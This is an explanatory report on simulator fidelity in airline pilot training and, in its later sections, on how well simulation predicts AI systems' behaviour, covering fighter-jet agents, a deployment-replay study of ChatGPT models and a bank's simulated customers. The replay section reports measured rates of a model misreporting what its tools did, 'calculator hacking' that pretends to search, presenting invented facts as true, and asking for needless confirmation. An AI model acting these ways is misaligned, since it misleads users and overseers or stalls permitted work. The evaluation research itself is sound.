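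The fidelity required depends on the task. One task is handling an engine failure during take-off, when the aircraft is already going too fast to stop safely. The regulation forbids practising this in a real airliner. Under the 2024 draft, a simulator used to complete the training must have the top grade in every feature except sound and vibration, where "representative" is enough. An ordinary Level C simulator falls short because its visuals are one grade too low.

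Suppose a European simulator, like the one in the FAA's example, misses Level D only because of its sound, which still earns a representative grade. The old system would class it as Level C. Its signature would show top grades for everything else, so unlike the ordinary Level C simulator, it would meet the draft's requirements for the engine failure.

The method could also save money, because an airline could teach the early lessons on cheaper equipment and keep its best simulators for the lessons that need them. According to AFM.aero's *EASA’s 2028 FSTD Rules Create New Course-Design Options for ATOs* (2026), a conventional airliner course includes at least 32 hours in qualified devices, normally at least 16 of them in a full flight simulator. The final guidance keeps the distinction between introducing and completing a task, and a course designed with the new method may spend fewer than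 16 hours in a full flight simulator.

### Approval for a task

Under the European Commission's regulation, a training organisation may use a device for an exercise only if the device's features are good enough for the pilot to develop the necessary skill at that stage of training. For an examination, they must be good enough for the pilot to demonstrate that skill. Both conditions depend on what the device is used for, and its realism can't be usefully judged without specifying a use.

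EASA's *Draft Annexes I, II, III, IV, V and VI* explains that a flight deck made of touchscreens can earn a generic or representative grade but never a specific one, which requires physical switches and controls. A touchscreen is good enough for learning where the switches are, but poor for learning to find them by touch, as a pilot might need to do in a smoke-filled cockpit.

An older Level D simulator can receive the top grade in all 14 features and still carry a restriction that rules out upset training, in which pilots learn to recover from stalls and extreme attitudes. It needs a separate evaluation for that training, because a simulator can reproduce an airliner's ordinary flight very well without having been checked beyond the stall.

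The practice returns desk for an AI agent could be just as uneven, with an exact copy of the payment system but crude simulated customers. An overall realism score would average the two, understating the realism of the payment system and overstating that of the customers.

### One letter or fourteen grades

The main advantage of a single level is that it ranks devices. A regulator can write "Level C or higher" into a rule, and an airline that rents a simulator abroad knows roughly what it will get. Signatures don't provide such a ranking. In theory, 14 features with four grades each allow more than 268 million combinations, and two devices can each be better than the other at something, as the FNPT II and the FTD 2 are. The Commission's rules for training other than type ratings still refer to the old levels, so the regulation has to specify which signature counts as equivalent to which level.

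Signatures also create more work. Every device needs an equipment specification list, a detailed record of what it contains and can do. AFM.aero notes that training organisations will have to obtain this information for each simulator they use, compare it with the requirements of each task, and keep their manuals and course approvals consistent with it. Authorities may also apply the system differently. For example, EASA lets each authority decide, case by case, whether a limitation in an evaluation report must also appear on the device's certificate.

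The signature is still clearly better for designing a course. The steep turn and the engine failure require different simulator features, and a letter does not show which features a device has. When announcing the change, EASA (2026) argued that the new system "reflects what training devices can actually do".

At first this will be only partly true. Some grades still combine unlike things. If a device simulates the hydraulics very well and the air conditioning badly, its certificate shows the higher grade for aircraft systems, with an asterisk and a note pointing to the equipment list. More importantly, owners of most existing full flight simulators can get a signature from the conversion table without a new evaluation. The simulator that failed only on sound would then receive the standard Level C grades, including the lower one for visuals. To get credit for the better visuals, the owner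 would have to apply for an evaluation under the new standards.

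## Simulator training in the aircraft: what carries over and what has misled pilots

Even a simulator with the top grade for every feature is useful only if what pilots learn in it works in the aircraft. Researchers call this carry-over "transfer of training". Transfer is positive when simulator practice reduces the time a pilot needs to learn in the aircraft, and negative when the pilot picks up a habit in the simulator that makes them fly the aircraft worse.

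### Counting the hours saved

The usual measure is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (aircraft hours without simulator training − aircraft hours with it) ÷ simulator hours.

Suppose students normally need 10 hours in an aircraft to master a skill, but only 7 if they first spend 5 hours in a simulator. The ratio of flying hours saved to simulator hours is (10 − 7) ÷ 5 = 0.6, so each simulator hour replaces 36 minutes of flying. If the simulator taught them bad habits and they needed 11 hours in the aircraft, the ratio would be −0.2.

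Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured the ratio for beginners at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a simple ground trainer, the Link GAT-1, alongside lessons in a small Piper Cherokee. They then compared how many hours each group flew in the aircraft before passing the final flight check.

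| Trainer hours | Students who passed | Average aircraft hours | Hours saved | Transfer effectiveness ratio | Hours saved per additional trainer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 13 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer each saved more than an hour and a half of flying, but the last four saved only about ten minutes each. With an instructor, the trainer cost $16 an hour and the aircraft $22. Going from three trainer hours to seven cost $64 and saved about $36 of flying, even though the average flying time saved per trainer hour still looked good over all seven. Povenmire and Roscoe put the break-even point, after which another trainer hour cost more than it saved, between the fourth and fifth hours.

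The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the averages leave out the 19 of 65 students who did not pass. A second measure, based on each student's learning curve, gave almost the same savings, but students varied so much that the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

The ratio also depends on more than the device. In 1969, 11 hours in the same model of trainer had saved 11.0 hours of flying on a comparable learning-curve measure, compared with 7.2 in the later experiment. That difference may be due to chance too, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the instructors' attitude to the trainer had changed the result. The instructors were enthusiastic about it in 1969, when it was new, but by 1972 it often broke down and they had lost patience with it.

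Nobody has a comparable ratio for an airliner. Zaal, Schroeder and Chung note in *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator* that researchers have never used a commercial transport aircraft for a true transfer experiment, which ends with a test in the real aircraft. Such experiments are expensive, disrupt training and can be dangerous. Researchers instead run quasi-transfer experiments, in which they train groups under different conditions and then test them all in the same high-quality simulator.

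### Does the cockpit have to move?

Much of this research concerns motion platforms. At the time of Zaal and colleagues' study, the FAA qualified roughly 800 devices, and about 80% of them could move in all six directions. According to *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator*, many smaller airlines had trouble getting access to qualified simulators because they were expensive and scarce. The FAA and the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, therefore spent more than a decade investigating whether pilots needed the most expensive features, starting with motion.

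One reasonable theory is that simulator motion should help more with sudden disturbances, such as an engine failure, than with manoeuvres pilots begin themselves. A pilot who begins a turn already expects the aircraft to move and can check the turn on the instruments. When an engine fails, the pilot can feel the aircraft swing wherever they happen to be looking. Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, in *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation*, report that 19 experts from industry, universities and the FAA agreed on this theory in 1996 but conceded that they had no evidence about motion's effect on transfer.

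The FAA and Volpe researchers then ran several quasi-transfer experiments, in which some pilots trained with the platform on and others with it off, before everyone took a test with it on. In the first, 42 crews practised an engine failure during take-off in a Level C simulator of a twin-engine turboprop. The researchers found no difference that would matter in operation. But this simulator did not reproduce the sideways push that pilots feel as the aircraft swings towards the failed engine, and that push may be the most useful cue.

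For the second experiment, the researchers used a Level D simulator of the Boeing 747-400 and adjusted its motion platform to suit the tasks. Forty 747 pilots flew two engine failures on take-off and two difficult approaches. Those who had trained with motion landed more softly than those who had trained without it, but further along the runway. They also followed the approach path less accurately, and after one of the engine failures they were slower to use the pedals. A third experiment, on the Boeing 717, involved 49 newly hired pilots who had not yet flown that aircraft. The group trained with motion controlled airspeed better and moved the control column less, but the researchers found few other differences.

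Summarising this work, Zaal and colleagues write that typical motion platforms made no difference to most measures of performance. Where there was a difference, pilots who had trained without motion more often did better. One explanation is that these pilots had learned to get more information from the instruments and the outside view, and could still use the motion when it was turned on. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues add that pilots reacted faster to an engine failure when the platform was moving, but not enough to control the aircraft better, and that a slightly moving seat worked just as well.

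Combining experiments gives much the same result. AVweb's *Simulator Training* reports that a 2005 meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies, found a slight advantage for motion that was not statistically significant. The estimate, from seven studies, was 0.16 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, this would put the average pilot trained with motion ahead of about 56% of those trained without it.

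Typical platforms may move too little to help. Zaal and colleagues tested this with NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator, which can move about ten times as far as a normal training simulator. They trained 61 private and other non-airline pilots with no motion, the motion of a small or large ordinary platform, or the NASA simulator's full motion, then tested everyone with full motion. The training condition affected at least one measure in every task, including where pilots touched down and how often they set off the stall warning again while recovering from a stall. Some of these effects were only marginally significant, and some were in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted.

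All of these experiments have the weakness that the final test was in a simulator instead of the aircraft. If the simulator's platform misrepresents a cue that matters in flight, pilots who learn to rely on the false cue will do well in the test. Studies with small groups can also miss a real effect, and comparing 40 measures at the usual 5% threshold will produce about two differences by chance alone, on average. The evidence shows neither that motion is useless nor that regulators need to require it. Regulators have mostly been cautious and kept the requirement. Europe's 2024 draft requires the top motion grade for completing training in engine failures on take-off, the task in which the first Volpe experiment found no benefit from motion.

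Greater physical fidelity therefore does not always mean greater training value. The GAT-1 was a crude copy of a light aircraft and still saved its first users a good deal of flying. But a physical cue can be essential if pilots would miss something without it. On some aircraft, airframe shaking, called buffet, is the only distinctive sign of a stall. Several airlines asked the FAA for permission to turn buffet down in their simulators to reduce wear. The FAA refused to allow arbitrary reductions, partly because, in one of its studies, all ten test pilots who had stalled a real Boeing 737 said strong buffet was important. The researchers in that study increased the buffet by a factor of 2.5 and flew about 700 stalls in five weeks with no reported damage to the simulator.

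### Outside the validation envelope

When a pilot flies a simulator into conditions where nobody has compared it with the aircraft, it still produces an airspeed and a bank angle, and the cockpit feels just as convincing. The eCFR text divides the range a simulator can fly into three regions. In the first, engineers fitted the model to flight-test data, and confidence is high. In the second, they relied on wind-tunnel tests or other dependable predictions, and confidence is moderate. The third is extrapolation, which the regulation calls a "best guess".

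One permitted way to extrapolate is to hold the last known value. Suppose engineers know a wing's lift up to an angle of attack of 20 degrees, and the simulator uses the 20-degree figure at all higher angles. At 30 degrees the simulated wing will still have that lift, though the real wing may have lost much of it. Training in recovery from extreme attitudes should therefore stay within the first two regions, apart from brief excursions. The instructor must have a display or equivalent that shows how far to trust the simulator during the manoeuvre.

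Stalls are the most important case. A wing stalls when its angle of attack becomes so large that air no longer flows smoothly over it and lift drops. The pilot has to lower the nose to reduce the angle, even if the ground is close and the pilot's instinct is to pull up. Many airliners have a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as a warning, and some also have a stick pusher, which pushes the column forward.

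Under the 2016 US rule, a simulator used for full-stall training must match the aircraft's stall-warning and stall speeds to within 3 knots. Up to the stall, its pitch angle and angle of attack must be within 2 degrees of the aircraft's. Past the stall, no numerical tolerances apply, and the simulator only has to show the correct trend. The preamble to the rule, the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016), gives two reasons. A stalled aircraft is so sensitive to small differences that it may roll left one time and right the next, so matching a single recording would prove little. The flights needed to collect more recordings can also be dangerous. The manufacturer Embraer pointed out that it flies some stall tests only with a safety device such as a tail parachute, and that using the parachute changes the recovery.

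Where flight tests would be too dangerous, the FAA accepts results from an engineering simulator. For the stall test, it does not apply its usual stricter tolerance to those results. The sponsor must also explain where the stall model came from and how it was built.

The FAA's justification is that pilots in a stall need to learn to reduce the angle of attack before dealing with any roll, so it doesn't matter whether the aircraft typically rolls 10 degrees left or 20 degrees right. But it says the simulator must roll if the aircraft tends to, or pilots will never practise resisting the temptation to level the wings first. The manufacturer Dassault objected that a model extended beyond the available data might behave very differently from the aircraft. The final rule lets the supplier of a stall model declare where data or reliable methods are lacking, which restricts the simulator to certain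 stalls. FlightSafety, a training company, asked whether there would be a release from liability if a model based on engineering judgement proved inadequate. The FAA said that it had no authority to grant one, but that engineers already use known physics to fill gaps elsewhere in a simulator. It also cited its own study, which found that stall models built by analysis can work for training if expert pilots check them thoroughly.

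The FAA's case for doing without exact figures is sound if the general character of the stall is right. A simulated stall that is too gentle would teach pilots that recovery is easy, and without numerical limits, the main safeguard against this is the expert pilot. The rule requires someone who has held a qualification for the aircraft and has personally stalled an aircraft covered by the same type rating. Some airlines asked whether experience in another approved simulator would be enough, but the FAA said no because the pilot would then be comparing one simulator with another. It allows exceptions when nobody suitable is available, which may happen with aircraft no longer in production.

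The rule also requires the model to remain usable to an angle of attack at least 10 degrees past the stall. CAE, a simulator manufacturer, considered this unnecessary in some cases, since a pilot who recovers properly reduces the angle at once. The FAA wanted to cover pilots who don't recover properly, and it decided how far past the stall they might go by using recordings from two crashes, which contained data that no test pilot could have collected safely. In one of the crashes, Pinnacle Airlines flight 3701 in 2004, the angle of attack exceeded the proposed range after about 11 seconds of repeated stick-pusher activations.

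The new requirements also apply to older simulators. Since 12 March 2019, airlines may use a simulator for full-stall training only if it has passed the additional evaluation. For some stalls, including those in a turn, older data packages contain no recordings to compare the simulator with, so the FAA accepts the expert pilot's judgement alone.

### Accidents in which the simulator or its use played a part

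The preamble lists four accidents in which poor simulator fidelity, or a simulator's inability to support certain training, "may have been a contributing factor". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, gave the simulators very different weight in each case.

The NTSB blamed simulators most directly in two less famous cases. In 1996 the crew of an Airborne Express DC-8 deliberately slowed the aircraft to the edge of a stall on a test flight after maintenance, lost control and crashed, killing all six people on board. The NTSB listed the company simulator's poor reproduction of the DC-8's stall among the contributing factors. In 2008 a Continental Airlines Boeing 737 ran off the side of a runway in Denver while taking off in a gusting crosswind. Everyone survived. The NTSB cited inadequate crosswind training across the industry, which it attributed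 to poor modelling of gusts in simulators. The 2016 rule added requirements for simulating both stalls and gusts.

#### American Airlines 587

American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, crashed in New York in November 2001, killing 265 people. Soon after take-off it met turbulence in the wake of another airliner. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard from one side to the other, and the resulting loads broke off the tail fin.

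The airline had trained its pilots with a simulator exercise in which wake turbulence seemed to roll a large airliner far onto its side. The simulator produced this effect by temporarily suppressing its response to the pilot's controls. The NTSB concluded that the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of wake turbulence and encouraged control movements that would have a very different effect in flight. It identified his pedal movements as the cause and named the training programme and the sensitive design of the rudder controls as contributing factors.

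This exercise overrode the simulator's aerodynamic model, so a better model would not have corrected it. Pilots can learn something false in a simulator that passes every test in its qualification guide if an instructor uses an unrealistic scenario. Under the current rule, instructors who teach upset recovery must be able to see the pilot's control movements and the aircraft's operating limits, which gives them a better chance of noticing a dangerous technique.

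#### Colgan Air 3407 and the law that followed

In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed, killing 50 people. When the stick shaker activated, the captain pulled the column back instead of pushing it forward, and he kept pulling against the stick pusher. According to the FAA, the aircraft stalled at an angle of attack of about 14 degrees, and the angle eventually reached 27.

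At the time, airline stall training mostly ended at the first warning. When evaluators tested stalls in simulators, they concentrated on the speed at which the aircraft stalled and paid little attention to how it behaved as the stall developed. The captain's training had therefore done little to prepare him for what he met. The NTSB nevertheless attributed the accident to his response, and listed contributing factors in the crew's monitoring and discipline and in the airline's procedures. It recommended training pilots in full stalls and making simulators good enough to support that training. It was the FAA that suggested simulator fidelity may itself have contributed.

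Congress responded with a law, signed in August 2010, that required the FAA to make airline crews train in recognising and recovering from stalls and upsets. The FAA added this training to its airline rules in 2013 and specified that it take place in simulators. It then found that many existing simulators might not represent the aircraft well enough, which led to the 2016 rule. The FAA estimated that modifying the simulators would cost $72.7 million.

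The new standard covers most, but perhaps not all, of the Colgan accident. The NTSB observed that the angle of attack had gone 13 degrees past the stall, while the rule requires simulators to cover only 10. The FAA counted from the angle at which the stick pusher activated, about 17.5 degrees, and noted that the angle peaked only after 30 seconds of wrong responses by the pilots. In training, an instructor should have stopped the exercise long before then.

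#### Air France 447

Four months after the Colgan crash, an Air France Airbus A330 fell into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and without reliable airspeed readings the computers could no longer provide the protection that normally prevents a stall. The pilots held the nose up and did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

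The French investigators found that the crew had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeeds. They asked European regulators to make simulators reproduce abnormal situations more faithfully and to include surprise in training. Their account of the accident centred on the crew's failure to recognise the stall and on confusing information in the cockpit. They did not present a simulator error as its cause.

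Airbus and Embraer later questioned why the 2016 rule treated aircraft with computerised stall protection differently from aircraft with stick pushers. The FAA cited this accident as an example of computerised protection failing. A simulator that meets the rule would still be of limited use for reproducing the whole descent, because the angle of attack was above 35 degrees for most of it, well beyond the required range. It is useful for teaching a crew to recognise the stall in the first seconds.

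#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a false reading from a single sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In May 2019 Boeing disclosed it had corrected its 737 MAX simulator software. Press reports said the software had understated how hard it was to turn the manual trim wheel at high speed. Pilots use this wheel to adjust the tail by hand after switching off the electric motors. The crew in the second crash had tried to adjust the tail this way and failed.

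The simulator flaw was serious, but the investigations did not identify it as the cause of either crash. Regulators had let pilots move from the previous 737 model to the MAX without simulator training, so most had never used the faulty simulator software. The FAA made simulator training a condition of the aircraft's return to service in 2020.

The NTSB concentrated instead on the simulations Boeing had used while designing the aircraft. To find out how pilots would cope if MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing had test pilots respond to the nose-down movement. It did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the pilots faced none of the false warnings that the same failure would set off. The crews in the accidents had to deal with the nose-down movement, a vibrating control column and conflicting airspeed readings all at once. A test that leaves out some effects of a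 failure can therefore mislead even if the simulated aircraft flies like the real one, and a test for rare failures in AI systems could mislead in the same way.

None of these problems would necessarily lower a transfer effectiveness ratio. The ratio measures how quickly pilots reach a standard in the situations examiners test. A course could save every pilot 20 hours of flying and also teach them a dangerous response to a situation most will never encounter.

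### The first flights with passengers

*The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* uses the term zero-flight-time training for courses taught entirely in a simulator. The pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may then have passengers on board, so any error in the simulator matters much more.

For this reason, new pilots first do their normal job on scheduled flights with an experienced pilot in the other seat, whom the airline has authorised to supervise and check others. For a jet, US airline rules generally require 25 hours of this operating experience. The pilot must also complete 100 hours of airline flying on the type, including the supervised hours, within about 120 days of passing the test, so that the new skills don't fade.

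Supervised flying is the closest thing airlines have to a routine test of transfer. The supervisor can see whether a pilot who landed well in the simulator also lands well at a busy airport, with real weather and an impatient controller on the radio. If many new pilots have the same difficulty, the airline has reason to suspect its course or its simulator. But 25 hours of supervised flying will almost certainly pass without an engine failure or a stall, and no supervisor would cause one with passengers on board, so the airline still depends on the simulator for emergencies.

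Some restrictions continue after the supervision ends. US rules generally prohibit an airline from pairing two pilots who each have fewer than 75 hours of airline flying on the type. If a first officer has fewer than 100 hours, the captain must normally make the take-offs and landings in difficult conditions, such as a slippery runway or a crosswind of more than 15 knots.

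## How well simulation has predicted one AI system's behaviour in use

AI agents have also moved from the simulator to the aircraft, with human pilots on board to supervise them. In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which an AI agent fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The agent won all five rounds, according to The Washington Times (2024). Over the next three years, several teams had such agents fly a real jet.

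### From simulated to real dogfights

The jet was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that test pilots can program to handle like other aircraft. The developers trained their agents mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation millions of times and receives rewards for good results. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that agents from two programmes made 12 flights against simulated opponents in December 2022. In September 2023 the agents began flying against a real F-16 flown by a human.

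The developers had to add structural limits before the first flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had contained no rules against overloading the airframe. An agent in such a simulation can win with turns that would break a real aircraft.

Other differences appeared only in flight. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but doesn't describe them. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the developers, gives more detail. An agent had to win more than 90% of its attacking engagements and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones to be ready for live flight. In early flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed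 according to its distance from the target, and engineers built that limit into the training. A win rate in simulation would not necessarily have revealed the problem.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Aerospace America adds that engineers often made changes overnight and loaded them while the jet was taxiing or airborne. This was a good way to improve the agents, but the original simulations are hard to score as predictions because the software kept changing between flights.

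The conditions were also narrow. The Air Current describes a safety system that monitors more than 200 limits and returns control to a human pilot when the aircraft approaches one of them. The pilots never had to use their own safety switch during the dogfights. The agents did not have to find their opponents with radar or cameras. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the other aircraft transmitted its position and movements to them. Officials have kept the results of the dogfights secret, so the public evidence shows that the agents could fly the real jet within these limits, but not how accurately simulation had predicted their performance.

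A later project, Have Remy, tried to prepare agents for unidentified differences between simulation and the real aircraft. Its engineers trained them in many simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that the range would cover the real aircraft. According to Aerospace America, at least five agents flew the X-62A in about half a dozen flights in 2025, evading simulated missiles. They mostly behaved as expected, but one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The participants judged the transfer from simulation to flight a success. A qualification test would need to compare how an agent behaves in flight with its simulated performance. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) mentions algorithms that monitor how closely the two match, but gives no figures.

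Simulation can differ from real flight in ways that a better flight model would not fix. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes two such differences for a small interceptor aircraft. Its controller had trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but in early flight tests it received data only 10 to 20 times a second. Each simulated engagement also ended when the interceptor reached its target, whereas in real flight it passed straight through a virtual target and then made an aggressive manoeuvre to find it again.

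### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Unlike the fighter programmes, OpenAI has published numerical forecasts alongside the results. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the company's replay method, which they call deployment simulation, on four ChatGPT models: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

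Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to compare two mortgages and then asked about early repayment. The researchers delete everything after the second question, and GPT-5.4 writes a new reply. Another language model, the grader, checks this reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work it has not done. After GPT-5.4's release, the same grader applies the same instructions to its real replies.

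If the grader flags K of N simulated replies, the forecast rate is

forecast rate = (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1).

The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the sample contains no examples. With none in 200,000 replies, for instance, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000. The researchers measure the error as a ratio:

multiplicative error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual) and (actual ÷ forecast).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of half or twice the actual rate scores 2. This ratio is more useful than a simple difference when some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others.

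The data included about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the other models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary consumer use. The same grader judged both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses a subtle lie in the simulated replies, it will probably miss the same kind of lie in the real ones, so the two rates can agree while both are too low. The FAA has a similar problem when a training simulator and its reference results come from the same engineering model.

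### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared a total of 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with the actual rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate.

The correlation overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. The forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 when it is calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates alone. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

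It is harder to predict which behaviours will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had zero failures, so the test could not show any change. When smaller changes were included, the gap narrowed, with deployment simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

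The next table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
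| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. The model's false statements about its tools more than tripled, and the forecast was almost exactly right. The worst result, in the last row, is for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. The forecast was 21 times too low and implied that this behaviour would nearly disappear, when it more than tripled.

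Before seeing the GPT-5.4 results, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption of no change. The data did not support it. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average (p = 0.66). The registered score measures how improbable each forecast made the observed count, so large errors on common behaviours affect it most. The poor forecast for invented facts cancelled the benefit of the good forecast for tools, and the forecast for calculator hacking made the method's overall score worse.

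The simulation's predictions were more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer does not know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

The published forecasts were blind but not made fully in advance. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and revised it on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The original forecasts did not beat the assumption of no change either.

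Outsiders can't normally obtain a company's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44, but the method still predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. That is useful to an outside auditor, though OpenAI can make much better predictions with its own records.

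### Errors from the environment and from changed traffic

Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations, to separate the error caused by an unfaithful replay from the error caused by changed requests. Apart from sampling noise, any difference between that replay and GPT-5.4's actual behaviour must come from the environment, since the model and the requests are the same. The difference between the replays on old and new openings shows the effect of changed requests.

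Suppose a model misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 replies in simulations that use the old openings, 20 times in simulations that use the new ones, and 40 times in real use. Changed traffic accounts for a factor of 2 and the simulated environment for another 2, so the original forecast is too low by a factor of 4. If the real rate were 10, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would match it despite both.

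The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was a difference between the software used for the replays and the software behind ChatGPT, and has since corrected it. This is encouraging, because engineers can repair a replay system more easily than they can predict what millions of people will ask. But the team diagnosed the fault after the fact, and only forecasts for later models can show whether the repair worked.

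Traffic also matters because rates of misbehaviour drifted from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical behaviour, this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next, but for the behaviours that varied most, the change of model had the larger effect. Some of the drift may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new standing instructions to the model. The researchers had drawn their openings from a long period and concluded that using the most recent conversations might have been better.

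### Imitating the tools

The OpenAI team's method uses a language model to imitate the tools' responses. The team tested it on roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

The imitator had four kinds of help. It could consult the original task, so that a command identical to one in that task got the same response, including any temporary failure. It could run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could also look up past tool calls and their responses, and read from live network services without changing anything.

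To check the result, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it was made with all four kinds. Random guessing would give 50%.

This is a strong result for realism, but the judge was a language model, and the team had spent eight rounds improving the imitator against it. A different judge might notice other flaws. A convincing continuation can also be wrong about an important file. Another result is more relevant to forecasting. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, its simulated rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. The original record helps less when a new model takes a very different route through a task, because the imitator then has to invent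 more of the answers.

### Nubank's simulated customers

Nubank, a digital bank, has tested simulation on a task much like the returns desk. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that helps Brazilian customers with bank card delivery. They used Snowglobe, a commercial simulator in which language models play the customers and invent the results when the agent uses a tool. Two of the sixteen authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and the others work for Nubank.

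Four versions of the agent had already served real customers. For each version, the researchers compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones. A language model applied five pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the agent had verified the customer's information. The table shows the average failure rate, along with the results of a simpler simulator that the team built by giving a language model plain instructions.

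| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the two in between. Its results had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last, so a team that relied on it might have withdrawn that version.

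However, four versions are very few. Snowglobe put five of the six pairs in the right order, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. Simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. The comparison that favours Snowglobe over a simpler alternative comes partly from the company that sells it, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

Nubank then used the simulator to develop a successor that handles more kinds of card request. Of five versions, the team preferred the one with the lowest rate of unnecessary transfers to human staff in simulation, 16.0% compared with 22.4% for the starting version. In a live trial with randomly assigned customers, the new agent raised the share of sessions completed without a request for human help by 4.9 percentage points. It also raised the customer satisfaction score by 36.7 points. This score is the percentage of customers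 who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not.

These are large gains with real customers, but the trial compared the new agent with the old card-delivery agent, not with the new agent's starting version. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing a version by simulation. Alcobaça and colleagues also don't report live results for the rejected versions, one of which might have done just as well.

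A second trial is better evidence for screening. The team tested 29 configurations of the agent, based on several freely available language models, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The model they chose was better than the existing one at gathering information from customers and completing conversations. It was much worse at looking up the status of a request, failing 35.2% of the time compared with 2.4%, so engineers revised its instructions before the live trial. In that trial, the new model raised the share of sessions completed without human help by another 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

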